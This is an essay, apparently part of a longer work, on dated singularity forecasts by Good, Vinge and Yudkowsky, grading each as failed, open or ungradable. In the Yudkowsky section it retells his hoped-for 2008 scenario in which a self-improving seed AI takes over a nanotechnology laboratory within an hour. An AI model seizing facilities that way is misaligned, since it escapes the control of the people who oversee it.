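# Dated Singularity Forecasts by Vinge, Yudkowsky, de Garis and Goertzel, and How They Fared

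## What a dated singularity forecast claims and how it can be graded

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which people create an intelligence greater than their own and cannot foresee or control the changes that follow. Between 1993 and the 2010s, Vinge, Yudkowsky, de Garis and Goertzel predicted dates for that event or for machines they thought would lead to it.

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. He gave his date in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. He was forecasting other people's work, whereas the other three hoped to build a thinking machine themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky was a self-taught programmer in his teens and early twenties when he made his forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016) notes in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*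 that Yudkowsky contributed heavily to a futurist mailing list called Extropy Chat and went on to co-found what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Hugo de Garis, an Australian-born researcher, was trying to grow "artificial brains", large neural networks that evolved in special hardware. Ben Goertzel, an American mathematician by training, founded companies to build a thinking machine. For these three, a date was partly a claim about their own projects, and a near date gave others a reason to back them.

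### Good's argument, and his date

The idea the four shared goes back to Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the war. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that later writers usually date to 1965, put it in a few lines. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
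2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine is therefore a better designer than any person. The best machine that people have managed to design is the ultraintelligent machine itself, so it can design something better than itself.
4. The new machine is a better designer again, and the step repeats. Good named the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought that it would leave human intelligence far behind.
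5. The first ultraintelligent machine is then the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good left the second half of step 3 for the reader to fill in. With it, the move from the first machine to the second follows almost from the definition. The repetition in step 4 is weaker. Each improvement might be smaller than the one before, or might wait on experiments and factories that take years however clever the designer is. Good had printed an earlier version of the argument in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), and an editor of that volume added a note along these lines: some scientific problems might hold out for a very long time even against a very good artificial intelligence. (The editor had psychical research in mind.)

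The argument also contains no date. It starts from a machine that already beats everyone at everything, and Good separately guessed how long people would need to build it. In the 1965 paper, he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would do so within the twentieth century. The century ended on 31 December 2000 without an ultraintelligent machine, so the forecast failed.

The forecast that failed was hedged, though. Someone who makes many forecasts at 55% should expect nearly half of them to miss, so one miss cannot show that the 55% was wrong. Retellings tend to drop the hedge. The web page *Timeline of AI timelines*, for example, lists the forecast as a flat prediction of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

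In the bolder 1962 version, Good proposed first building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spending many times more to reach that of a human baby, and then a little more to reach "the baby Newton and better". People would teach this machine how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978, "for what it is worth", at a cost of $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He gave no derivation for the year, but he supported the cost with arithmetic based on about ten billion neurons in the cerebral cortex, perhaps a hundred dendrites on each, and electronic parts that would run about a million times faster than a neuron.

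### Four events under one name

Talk of the Singularity runs several events together, and a date can be right for one of them and wrong for the rest.

Hardware parity is the point at which a computer matches an estimate of the human brain's processing power. Whether a computer has reached it depends on the estimate used. At a 1992 workshop that Vinge describes, guesses at how far the best computers fell short ranged from a factor of a thousand to a factor of ten billion. Parity also measures only speed, so a computer can reach it even if nobody knows what program to run on it.

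Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine with roughly human ability across intellectual tasks. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, use the phrase "human-comparable cognitive performance". AGI need not lead to an intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) distinguish the two and say that an explosion "may" follow shortly after human-level AI. Good's argument does not cover the step from one to the other, because it starts with a machine that already far surpasses any human intellectually.

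Superhuman intelligence requires more than AGI does. Vinge's *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007) defines the new creatures as ones that "surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension", so a machine that proved theorems better than any mathematician but planned a kitchen renovation worse than a competent builder would not qualify. The creature could also be a person with a radically improved brain, since Vinge wrote that people might "create (or become)" it.

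The last event is the social upheaval that forecasters expect from such a machine. In 1962 Good foresaw rapid monthly advances in medicine, a lesser role for human scientists, unemployment from cheap robots, and machines offering advice on politics. Vinge expected the human era to end shortly after superhuman intelligence arrived. Upheaval is a poor sign that the machine exists, because ordinary automation can put people out of work too. It is also the hardest event to check. Good wrote in 1965 that the explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way", which gives graders nothing specific to look for. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge allowed that a slow transition might take years and that its exact beginning and end might be "a matter of debate".

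The word "Singularity" has more than one meaning. *Singularity*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site with roots in Yudkowsky's circle, describes three schools of thought. The first expects information technology to keep improving exponentially, and its best-known member, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, dates the Singularity to 2045. The second follows Vinge in stressing that people cannot predict what minds smarter than theirs will do. The third treats Good's feedback loop as the central idea. For dating purposes, Vinge and Good are close enough to share a definition of the Singularity as the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, together with the runaway change they expect to follow. Kurzweil reached 2045 by different reasoning, so it is a mistake to treat his date and Vinge's as rival answers to the same question without first checking what each man was dating.

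### Four kinds of date

The year in a forecast can also mean different things. Good's forecast of 1978 was a point estimate, a single best guess. His later forecast, "c. 1994 ± 10", was also a best guess, but with a margin of ten years either way.

In a surprise interval, the forecaster names two years and says he would be surprised if the event happened before the first or after the second, as Vinge did with 2005 and 2030. The interval commits the forecaster at both ends, but it doesn't specify which year inside it is most likely or how surprised he would be by an event outside it.

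People often set target dates they expect to miss. Muehlhauser quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec's recollection that John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. That goal shows what McCarthy hoped to do, but it is weaker evidence of what he expected.

A conditional forecast applies only if a stated condition is met, typically that the work receives funding. Armstrong and colleagues have a separate category, which they call plans, for predictions that a certain programme of work will succeed if someone carries it out. If nobody does, the prediction goes untested.

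Suppose an engineer writing about superhuman intelligence in 2000 mentions the year 2020. By 2026 nobody has built a machine with superhuman intelligence, and the engineer has never received the funding he wanted.

| What the engineer wrote in 2000 | Kind of date | Verdict in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "It will arrive in 2020." | Point estimate | Failed |
| "I'll be surprised if it arrives before 2020 or after 2040." | Surprise interval | Open |
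| "My laboratory aims to have it running by 2020." | Target date | Ungradable as a forecast, though he missed the target |
| "It will arrive by 2020 if the government gives us $50 million a year." | Conditional forecast | Ungradable, since the money never came |

Small changes would reverse these verdicts. If the government had provided the money, the conditional forecast would have failed along with the point estimate. If the engineer had added that he fully expected to hit his target, he would have made a forecast, and it would have failed too. If he had promised only a computer with the brain's processing power by 2020, he might well have been right, even without a thinking machine.

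### Reaching a verdict

Grading starts from the forecaster's own words because summaries of AI forecasts are unreliable. Muehlhauser checked the originals of many forecasts and often found that secondary sources had misreported them. One of the most quoted is the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon's claim that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything like AGI, since in the same passage he expected people to keep a comparative advantage in driving earth-moving equipment and in face-to-face service. A worse case is a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, which reported that the AI researcher Marvin Minsky had predicted a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied ever having said it, and the article got at least one basic fact wrong, giving Alan Turing's first name as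 "Ronald".

Next, the grader decides exactly what event the forecast predicts. Some forecasters leave this vague. Armstrong and colleagues mention a forecast of an AI "Omega point" in 2040, which a reader cannot check without working out what would count as one. They warn against exaggerating claims the grader dislikes or weakening claims the grader favours, and recommend using the most reasonable version that facts could still refute. If a forecaster meant something unusual by "Singularity", the grader uses that meaning.

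A deadline of "within twenty years" runs from the date of writing, which reprints obscure. Muehlhauser dates Simon's twenty-year forecast to 1960, which puts the deadline in 1980, while *Timeline of AI timelines* dates it to 1965, which puts the deadline in 1985. A forecast that gives a range of years can't be said to have missed its deadline until the last year of the range has ended.

Only conditions that the forecaster stated at the time can excuse a missed forecast. Armstrong and colleagues recommend identifying the hidden assumptions behind a prediction, including ones its author never noticed. That is good advice for understanding an argument, but it is too generous for grading. Almost any failed forecast assumed that the research would go well, so if unstated assumptions could excuse a miss, almost no forecast would count as a failure.

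Each forecast receives one of three verdicts. It has failed if its date passed without the event, is open if its date has not passed, and is ungradable if its wording, or a condition that nobody met, prevents a decision. There is no verdict for success because nobody has yet built a machine that surpasses people in every intellectual respect.

A forecast graded "failed" had the wrong date, but the forecaster may still have reasoned well. Armstrong and colleagues examined the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field. They found its expectations wildly inaccurate, but concluded that it would have seemed the most reliable estimate available at the time.

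When a forecaster changes his date, the old and new forecasts are graded separately. Otherwise, he could avoid ever failing by revising each date before it passed. In a 1959 report, Good gave "a really useful artificial brain" 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which makes a range from about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he said 1978, in 1965 probably before the end of the century, and in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970) about 1994, plus or minus ten years. His central date moved about 15 years later in the 11 years between 1959 and 1970. Anyone who graded only the latest of these forecasts would have had nothing to mark as failed until the end of 2004.

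The forecasts of 1962, 1965 and 1970 have all failed. The 1959 forecast is harder to grade, both because "really useful" is so loose and because Good made it conditional on someone building the artificial brain within the next hundred years. If someone builds it between now and 2059, the forecast failed because his estimate was too early. If nobody does, the condition was never met and the forecast could never have been graded.

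## Vinge: superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030

Vinge talked about the Singularity for about ten years before he put a date on it. In *Vernor Vinge*, a 2003 interview, he told Blaschke that he first used the word in this sense in 1982, on a panel at an AI conference. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists an opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni* as his first attempt at the subject in print. The line usually quoted from it, as in Pam's *Vernor Vinge obituary* (2024), is "we will soon create intelligences greater than our own", but "soon" is too vague to grade. No known statement of his from the 1980s names a year, so his dated forecasts begin with the NASA paper of March 1993.

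### From hardware to a date

In the paper, Vinge described four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might come about:

1. People build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than any human.
2. A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman entity.
3. The link between a person and a computer becomes so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent.
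4. Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

Vinge gave the number of routes as a reason for confidence, since any one of them would be enough. But the routes are not fully independent, because all four would have suffered if computer hardware had stopped improving. He wrote in 1993 that the first three rely largely on better hardware. In an annotated reprint of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he added that the biological route also relies on it indirectly.

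The performance of computer hardware had risen along a steady curve for decades, and "based largely on this trend" Vinge believed that someone would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He didn't show how to calculate the year from the curve, but he explained some of his reasoning. He thought it was probably foolish to expect computers to match human intelligence before they were as powerful as a human brain. Writing the software would then take false starts and experiments, so self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. He expected machines more intelligent than people to follow shortly after the first one that equalled a person.

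That reasoning is hard to reconcile with his dates. Most participants at a 1992 workshop he cited put hardware parity ten to forty years away, or between 2002 and 2032. If parity came late in that range, Vinge's outer limit of 2030 left no time for the software, which he expected to be the tricky part. The novelist and critic Damien Broderick, in *Excerpts from The Spike*, connects 2005–2030 with the more optimistic hardware estimates, under which a computer only a hundred or a thousand times better than those of the day could mimic a human mind.

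Vinge's forecast did not depend on politics or money, so neither a ban nor a lack of funds could excuse a miss. He argued that every advance in automation gives such a large economic and military advantage that a country banning the research would only ensure that someone else got there first. In a 1997 interview that the philosopher Max More reproduces in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he added that a crash government programme would probably not help.

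### Platt's objection

The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years. A forecast of success "within thirty years" can be repeated every year, and it has no fixed deadline if listeners forget when it was first made. To avoid what he called "a relative-time ambiguity", Vinge added, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

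Naming a calendar year stops a deadline from sliding, but it doesn't answer the other part of Platt's complaint, that three decades of similar claims had come to nothing. Vinge also had an answer to that, though he didn't present it as one. If human-level AI needs hardware as powerful as the brain, the earlier enthusiasts were bound to fail because their computers were far too weak. This explains the old failures but doesn't show that the new hardware would be enough.

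Vinge gave fixed dates so that his forecast would not be open-ended, but journalists soon dropped them. When he retired from teaching, the *San Diego Union-Tribune* reported his view as "In 20 years, superintelligent computers will outsmart humans", a line quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Vinge seen as technoprophet*.

### Three claims to grade

Vinge opened the abstract of his 1993 paper by predicting, "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." The deadline was March 2023, but the claim can't be graded as worded because Vinge didn't say whether "means" includes the know-how. If it does, the claim looks false, since nobody in 2023 could demonstrate that they knew how. If hardware alone is enough, the claim could still prove true. For example, somebody might write a superhuman program in 2035 and find that it would have run on the computers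 of 2023. The next sentence of the abstract, in which Vinge predicted that the human era would end "shortly after", can't be graded either.

In the body of the paper, Vinge makes a plainer claim, that superhuman intelligence would be created within the next thirty years. This had not happened by March 2023 or by the end of that year, so the claim failed. Counting a person with a good computer as superhuman, by the third route, does not rescue the claim, because by that standard it was already true when Vinge made it. He remarked in 1993 that a PhD with a workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test in existence. A person with a computer also fails to meet his stricter 2007 definition, which requires superiority in every area.

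Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and the forecast remains open until the end of 2030.

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if the event occurred after 2030. Read literally, this would not be contradicted if the event never occurred, and he allowed in the same paper that the Singularity might never happen. But Boing Boing's *Vernor Vinge predicts singularity by 2030* (2009) quotes him as saying he would "be surprised if it hadn't happened by 2030". Since he came to describe 2030 as a deadline, it is fair to grade the 1993 interval as one too.

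People may also disagree about what counts as the arrival of superhuman intelligence. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like a person's but much faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever produce a human insight. A mind that was only faster might fit his 1993 phrase "greater than human intelligence" but not his later definition.

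A contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998) also asked whether a superintelligence with foreseeable effects would be a Singularity. Vinge had already written that superhumanity was "the essence" of the Singularity, so his forecast can be graded on whether superhuman intelligence appeared, even if its effects were foreseeable.

### Why one side says 2023 and the other 2030

Critics usually quote the abstract. The *Vernor Vinge* entry in Boys Who Cried AI, a web archive of AI predictions, gives the predicted arrival as 2023 and the status as closed. The compiler quotes the sentence about technological means, then marks it wrong because 2023 passed without superhuman intelligence. This confuses having the means to create superhuman intelligence with creating it. The sentence in the body about the creation itself would have supported the verdict much better.

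Defenders of Vinge's forecast quote the range 2005 to 2030. History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* presents this range as a refinement of his thirty-year estimate, which would make 2030 the date by which to judge the forecast. *Deep Dive The Coming Technological Singularity* (2023) is a LessWrong post whose author works out that Vinge meant "this year", then finds the 2030 limit a few lines later.

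The interval from 2005 to 2030 ends seven years after the thirty-year deadline, so "refinement" isn't quite the right word for it. The two statements are consistent if Vinge thought the event likely by 2023 and a later arrival possible, but would have been surprised by one after 2030. On that reading, the critics are right that one forecast failed and the defenders are right that another is still open, but both are wrong to treat their own date as the only one in the paper.

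### Signs on the way

Vinge also described the signs he expected as the Singularity approached. In 1993 he predicted that automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs, leaving the truly productive work to a shrinking elite and fulfilling old predictions of technological unemployment. He also expected radical ideas to become commonplace faster. New ideas took decades to spread when he began writing, but by 1993 he put the lag at about eighteen months, though he conceded that he might just be losing his imagination. He expected science-fiction writers' difficulty in seeing past the near future to spread to other creative work. He had heard comic-book writers worry about how to create spectacular effects once ordinary technology could produce everything visible.

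Vinge thought the event that set off the runaway could surprise even the researchers responsible, who might only have been adjusting the parameters of models that had never done anything interesting.

In 1993, Vinge wrote that the main sign against his forecast would be hardware levelling off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design of ever more complex chips. Computers would be very powerful, but none would "wake up". He gave no date for any other such sign in the paper.

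Vinge's annotated version added what he now thought was the best argument against the Singularity, that people might have the hardware but never manage to organise it into anything superhuman. He put this as a half-joking law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles every couple of years. The counterpoint is that the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness. If hardware improves from a thousand units to a million, its base-ten logarithm goes from three to six, so a machine a thousand times better runs software that is at best twice as effective. Exponential progress in chips would then produce only linear progress in software.

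Vinge therefore suggested watching how well people coped with large software projects and how well they applied ideas from biology to large parallel and networked systems. In Vinge (2005), *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, given to a computing conference, he named neural nets and genetic programming as examples of the biological approach, and imagined programming becoming more like teaching.

He gave his fullest account of failure in the 2007 talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, under the title "The Age of Failed Dreams". Vinge presented it as a set of symptoms, most of which form a causal chain:

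1. People go on producing software by ordinary software engineering.
2. Projects meant to exploit better hardware fail more and more spectacularly, some so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Large attempts at total automation fail too. His example was a bug that brings a dozen aircraft to the same point in the sky.
3. Customers stop demanding faster hardware because nobody can use it properly.
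4. Manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law ends even though no physical barrier is in sight.
5. Basic research in materials science stagnates, partly because it has no new generations of computers to work with.
6. Simple, regular hardware such as data storage keeps improving longest. People end up with superb audio-visual entertainment and enormous databases that they lack the software to exploit.
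7. Hardly anyone is surprised when strong AI and advanced nanotechnology never arrive.

In 1993 Vinge had suggested that the Singularity might not happen because chip design could not be automated. In the later talk, the failure starts with software in general, and hardware progress falters because customers give up. Vinge told the audience that the early part of this was already visible in huge failed projects at the FBI, the tax authorities and air traffic control. The list makes it much clearer than the 1993 paper did what evidence would count against the forecast, but it has no timetable. The only year it mentions is 2040, in a joke about elderly nerds wandering around a retirement home asking where the Singularity is.

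### Keeping the date, 1997 to 2010

Vinge repeated his interval for at least seventeen years, with small changes. In the 1997 interview he said his estimates had not changed, but gave them as "before 2004 or after 2030", which looks like a slip. He added that he did not regard the event as a certainty. A note dated 2003 in the annotated essay says he still found the range reasonable. In the interview with Blaschke, published that year, he said the Singularity "may not happen at all."

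The science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling attacked the idea in a June 2004 lecture for the Long Now Foundation, a group that promotes long-term thinking. Sterling (2004), in *The Singularity*, called it an "end-of-history notion" that was showing its age. It was almost 2005, he said, and the world was still intelligible. This is a weak objection to Vinge's date, since 2005 was the earliest year in which superhuman intelligence would *not* have surprised him. Sterling's objection about definitions was stronger. He argued that if nobody says what "intelligence" measures, its growth can be made to reach infinity as easily as by dividing by zero. He also mocked enthusiasts for trusting a smooth line on a graph. Vinge had written that without superhuman minds people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed, and Sterling thought this described 2004 very well.

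Vinge's surviving talk notes don't mention Sterling by name, but they touch on several of his points. The 2007 definition is more specific about what would qualify as superhuman, but it still provides no scale, so the complaint about "intelligence" still applies. Vinge came close to agreeing with Sterling about graphs. In his USENIX talk of April 2005, he warned his audience against accepting any trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", though his own thirty-year claim rested largely on one. In his notes for a talk in July 2010, Vinge (2010) addressed the jibe that the Singularity is a "Rapture of the Nerds", a phrase Sterling had used for one group of believers. His reply, which has no bearing on the dates, was that the Singularity invites all kinds of religious analogies. A world full of networked sensors and processors, one of his possible routes to the Singularity, looked to him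 more like animism than apocalypse.

The USENIX talk offered four scenarios rather than a single extrapolation. In "The Machines Stop", some disaster such as an electromagnetic pulse destroys the semiconductors on which everything depends. In "Legacy Software Forever", progress levels off. In the third, hardware keeps improving long enough for the Singularity to follow. The fourth, "Ubiquitous Law Enforcement", is about surveillance and control and isn't tied to any particular hardware curve. Vinge called the Singularity the most likely of the non-disaster scenarios. In his September 2005 talk for Accelerating Change, he said much the same and added that the Singularity was "not at all a sure thing".

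This formula, which he used again in 2007 and 2010, is weaker than it sounds, because the most likely non-catastrophic outcome can still have a probability below 50%. For example, someone could give catastrophe a 40% chance, the Singularity 35% and stagnation 25%. That person would have no reason to be surprised at reaching 2031 without a Singularity.

In *The Singularity*, a special report for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* (Zorpette, Horgan and colleagues, 2008), Vinge reconciled the two positions by standing by 2030 on the assumption that no catastrophe stopped the work. He had attached no such condition to the interval in 1993. If a nuclear war halted computing research in 2028, the 1993 forecast would fail, but the 2008 one could not be graded. Vinge had said only that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came after 2030, but in the same report the science journalist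 John Horgan turned this into a flat claim that it would happen "no later than 2030". The roboticist Rodney Brooks, also writing in the report, strongly suspected that machines with recognisably human cognition would not arrive before then.

Vinge is last known to have given these years in the 2010 talk. He said friends were asking him whether the Singularity was on schedule, and he answered that it was, with the same limits of 2005 and 2030. As evidence, he noted that computers seemed to be keeping up with roboticist Hans Moravec's hardware forecasts. He spoke on related subjects in 2012 and 2013, and the 2013 reprint of his essay kept the 2003 note without adding a newer one. He died on 20 March 2024, a year after his thirty-year deadline and more than six years before the end of 2030.

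### What an unchanged interval implies

Vinge did not put a number on how surprised he would be, so the percentages here are only an illustration. Suppose the interval gets a 90% chance, spread evenly over the 26 years from 2005 to 2030, with 5% before it and 5% after it, counting "never" as after. Each year in the interval then gets 90 ÷ 26, or about 3.5%.

On these numbers, the chance that superhuman intelligence would arrive by the end of 2023 was about 71%, which agrees well with Vinge's stated belief that it would arrive within thirty years.

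Now suppose that nothing has happened by the end of 2026. Four years of the interval remain, worth about 13.8% of the original total, along with the 5% for later. Together they make 18.8%, and since every earlier date has dropped out, that 18.8% has to become the whole. The years 2027–2030 get 13.8 ÷ 18.8, or about 73%, and the remaining 27% falls later. The same sum can be done for any year:

| No Singularity by the end of | Chance that it comes by 2030 | Chance that it comes later or never |
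|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 95% | 5% |
| 2009 | 94% | 6% |
| 2023 | 83% | 17% |
| 2026 | 73% | 27% |
| 2029 | 41% | 59% |

In 2010, Vinge told his friends that things were on schedule. Five years without superhuman intelligence had raised the chance of it not arriving by 2030 only from 5% to about 6%, so he could repeat his forecast without new evidence, and repeating it added little support.

Each uneventful year counts against the forecast more than the one before. On the same assumptions, the chance that superhuman intelligence arrives in the next twelve months, given that it hasn't yet, is about 4% at the start of 2005 and about 18% at the start of 2027. Someone who simply keeps the 1993 forecast should therefore become more confident each year that it will arrive within twelve months, but less confident that it will arrive by 2030.

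The exact figures depend on what "surprised" means. If it means a 10% chance on each side of the interval instead of 5%, the split at the end of 2026 is 55% for 2027 to 2030 and 45% for later. On either reading, someone who in 2027 would still be as surprised by a date after 2030 as Vinge would have been in 1993 has changed the forecast, and only new evidence about the machines could justify the change. To leave only 5% for later, that person must put 95% on four years, or nearly 24% on each, about seven times each year's share in the original forecast.

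## Yudkowsky: the dates 2021, 2010 and 2005, and their disavowal

Yudkowsky's dates changed quickly, whereas Vinge kept the same interval for at least seventeen years. In September 1998, the essay on Yudkowsky's website gave about 2035 as the date when computers would equal the human brain. By January 2001, when he was 21, he was talking about a Singularity in 2008. He later disowned nearly everything he had written in those years, and people still argue over how much of it should count against him.

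### Infinite speed in four years

Yudkowsky first put the essay, "Staring into the Singularity", online in 1996 and kept revising it. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, opens by asking what happens to the regular doubling of computing speed once AIs running on those computers do the research. His answer takes four steps:

1. Human engineers double the speed of computers every two years.
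2. Those are two years of work, so the pace depends on how fast the engineers work.
3. Suppose AIs as able as human engineers take over. They also need two years of work to double the speed, but they then run on computers twice as fast, so their next two years of work take one calendar year.
4. The doubling after that takes six months, the next one three months, and so on.

The doubling times of 2, 1, ½, ¼, … years add up to four years, because each covers half of the time remaining. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into the four years after AIs reach human equivalence. At the end of that period computing power becomes, on paper, infinite, which mathematicians call a singularity.

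The second step is the doubtful one, and the economist Robin Hanson attacked it in a mailing-list debate in September 1998. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) preserve fifteen posts from the debate. Hanson argued that if more thinking meant faster doubling, the doubling time should have shrunk as the number of thinkers grew. The human population had tripled since 1930, but the doubling time had not shrunk to match. He didn't think it had shrunk in proportion to the number of hardware researchers either, though he asked whether anyone had figures. Damien Sullivan, another list member, pointed out that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next. He expected more of this to produce exponential growth and saw no reason why it should be explosive.

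The result depends heavily on that step. Suppose that only half of the two years of work behind each doubling is thinking, and the rest is building factories and running tests, which faster minds cannot speed up. The first doubling still takes two years, but the second takes a year and a half, the third a year and a quarter, and later ones get ever closer to a year each. These times have no finite total, so computers would keep doubling in speed about once a year but never become infinitely fast.

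In *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Yudkowsky (1998) told Hanson that he had meant the series to introduce the idea of positive feedback and that it did not describe a plausible situation. He also called it pessimistic, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. Hanson (1998) answered that it was by far the most technical argument about timing he had found on Yudkowsky's pages. Both may have been right, in which case nothing there gave much support to any date.

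### What was supposed to happen in 2021

People usually quote the year 2021 from the essay. Papworth (2005) copied out the passage in a blog post, *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*. Just after the series reaches the word "Singularity", Yudkowsky invites the reader to plug in current computing speeds, the current doubling time and an estimate of the brain's processing power, "and the numbers match in: 2021."

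It isn't obvious whether 2021 was his date for computers matching the brain or for the end of the series. The series ends four years after computers match the brain, so it would end in 2025 on the first reading, and computers would have matched the brain in 2017 on the second.

The first reading is better. The three numbers are those needed to calculate when a computer will catch up with a brain, and "match" is a natural word for that. Hanson's quotation shows that the 1998 text also projected the hardware trend to date human equivalence. On this reading, Yudkowsky predicted the Singularity for 2025, and people who give the date as 2021 are four years too early. The verdict is the same for both dates, since 2025 has also passed.

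In September 1998 the essay gave 2035 for human equivalence, which rules out 2021 on either reading. So the 2021 date doesn't go back to 1996 either, unless Yudkowsky dropped it and later restored it. It was in the essay by October 2005, when Papworth copied it, and probably by version 1.2.5 of May 2001, which has the same opening.

By May 2001, Yudkowsky expected the Singularity well before 2021. In the essay, he follows the 2021 projection with "But personally, I'd like to do it sooner." He was contrasting the year the hardware trend would lead to on its own with what he hoped to bring about. The projection has failed as a date for the Singularity, but it is also a poor guide to what he thought would happen.

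### Hopes and expectations, 1998 to 2000

Yudkowsky considered the guess based on his own plans better informed. In the reply to Hanson, he explained why he believed the Singularity would happen: "Because I, personally, think I can do it." He added that others might be able to do it too. He thought that with a computer as powerful as the brain and the help of a Manhattan Project, he could have an AI with superhuman scientific and technological abilities running within five years. With much less computing power, it would probably take ten years and use a substantial fraction of the internet of the day. He expected the Singularity to follow between an hour and a year later.

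This forecast was conditional on Yudkowsky being given a Manhattan Project, which never happened, so it can't be graded. It does show that he treated hardware and software as separate problems. He left the hardware to other people and was confident about the software because he thought he could write it.

He made a similar distinction a year later when somebody asked where his figure of 2020 came from. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Singularity?*, answered that 2020 was how long AI researchers would take "if I'm not running things". He added that he would like to have it done by 2005. So 2020 was an expectation about everyone else, and 2005 was a wish about himself. (The writer Kevin Kelly's later list of predictions has Yudkowsky under 2005.)

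The most precise date Yudkowsky ever gave for the Singularity was 8 January 2008. *The next 100 months* (Yudkowsky, 1999) describes people all over the world lending their spare computing power to charity that day, with his planned Singularity Institute as the day's recipient. The institute starts a seed AI, an AI built to improve its own design until it exceeds human intelligence. At 9 a.m. Eastern time the AI gets past its last bottleneck. By 10 a.m. it has taken over a small nanotechnology laboratory in the institute's basement, and the Singularity occurs at 2 p.m., with "No time to panic."

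Yudkowsky labelled this his "hoped-for timeline", so it is not a forecast. Even the year may come partly from the title of the discussion, since he was writing in October 1999 and a hundred months from then is February 2008.

On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky announced a serious version of the plan to the mailing list, with a target date of 2010, "Assuming we get started soon" (Yudkowsky, 2000). *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) also set 2010 as the date for finishing, with 2005 "being preferable". He wrote that this was "not the most likely date" and that he was describing how to change the future, not projecting its course.

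Yudkowsky had worked backwards to this target from his fear of nanotechnology, which the engineer Eric Drexler had popularised as tiny machines that build things molecule by molecule. He expected armies to turn them into weapons that could kill everyone. He compared technologies by their "Current Rate No Singularity" (CRNS) date, the year each would arrive if progress continued at its present pace and nobody intervened. His CRNS date for AI was 2020. He gave nanotechnology even odds of arriving by 2012, then wrote that recent breakthroughs and investments might have brought this forward to 2010 or earlier. By these estimates, the weapons would come first unless someone sped AI up by at least ten years. He thought this possible because AI was comparatively easy to invest in.

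The target of 2005 to 2010 therefore reflects when Yudkowsky thought AI was needed, far more than how long it would take to build. He guessed that about $100,000 would get the work started, and that $300,000 would keep it going for three years with two programmers. He conceded that two full-time programmers were unlikely to bring about the Singularity. He hoped they would attract volunteers whose work would give rise to an AI industry, and that this industry would supply the effort a seed AI required. In the same document he called a true mind too complex for any one project "with a realistic level of funding".

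Yudkowsky's forecasts for nanotechnology did worse than his target for AI, because they were expectations with probabilities attached. He gave a 95% chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020, but nobody has built the kind of machine Drexler described. He based the range mostly on experts' guesses, including Drexler's, and adjusted it for the news since 1995.

The forecast of AI by 2020 has failed as well. Yudkowsky had attached the condition that he wasn't running things, and he wasn't.

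### Why 2008

Yudkowsky's dates were targets or wishes until 2000, but in January 2001 he gave one as an expectation. Jim Fehlinger had remarked on a mailing list that the date had moved from 2035 to 2025 and now to 2008, when he would still be paying off his mortgage. In *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, Yudkowsky (2001) advised him to keep up the payments, because the range still went up to 2020. He added that 2025 now seemed "so ridiculously far beyond the point of expected Singularity" that Fehlinger could rely on that date.

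The main reason he gave was that he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself on a Beowulf network", a cluster of ordinary computers linked together. He had once imagined the whole human race pooling its computing power to run the first seed AI. A year after writing that a mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding, he thought a small private team could build one.

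His second reason was that neurons fire at most a couple of hundred times a second, so the brain needs its vast number of them mainly to do in one step what a fast chip does in many. He cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by "three or four orders of magnitude" from 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, which he had expected computers to reach in 2025. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a thousandfold increase takes about 15 years and a ten-thousandfold increase about 20, so computers would reach the lower estimates in 2010 or 2005.

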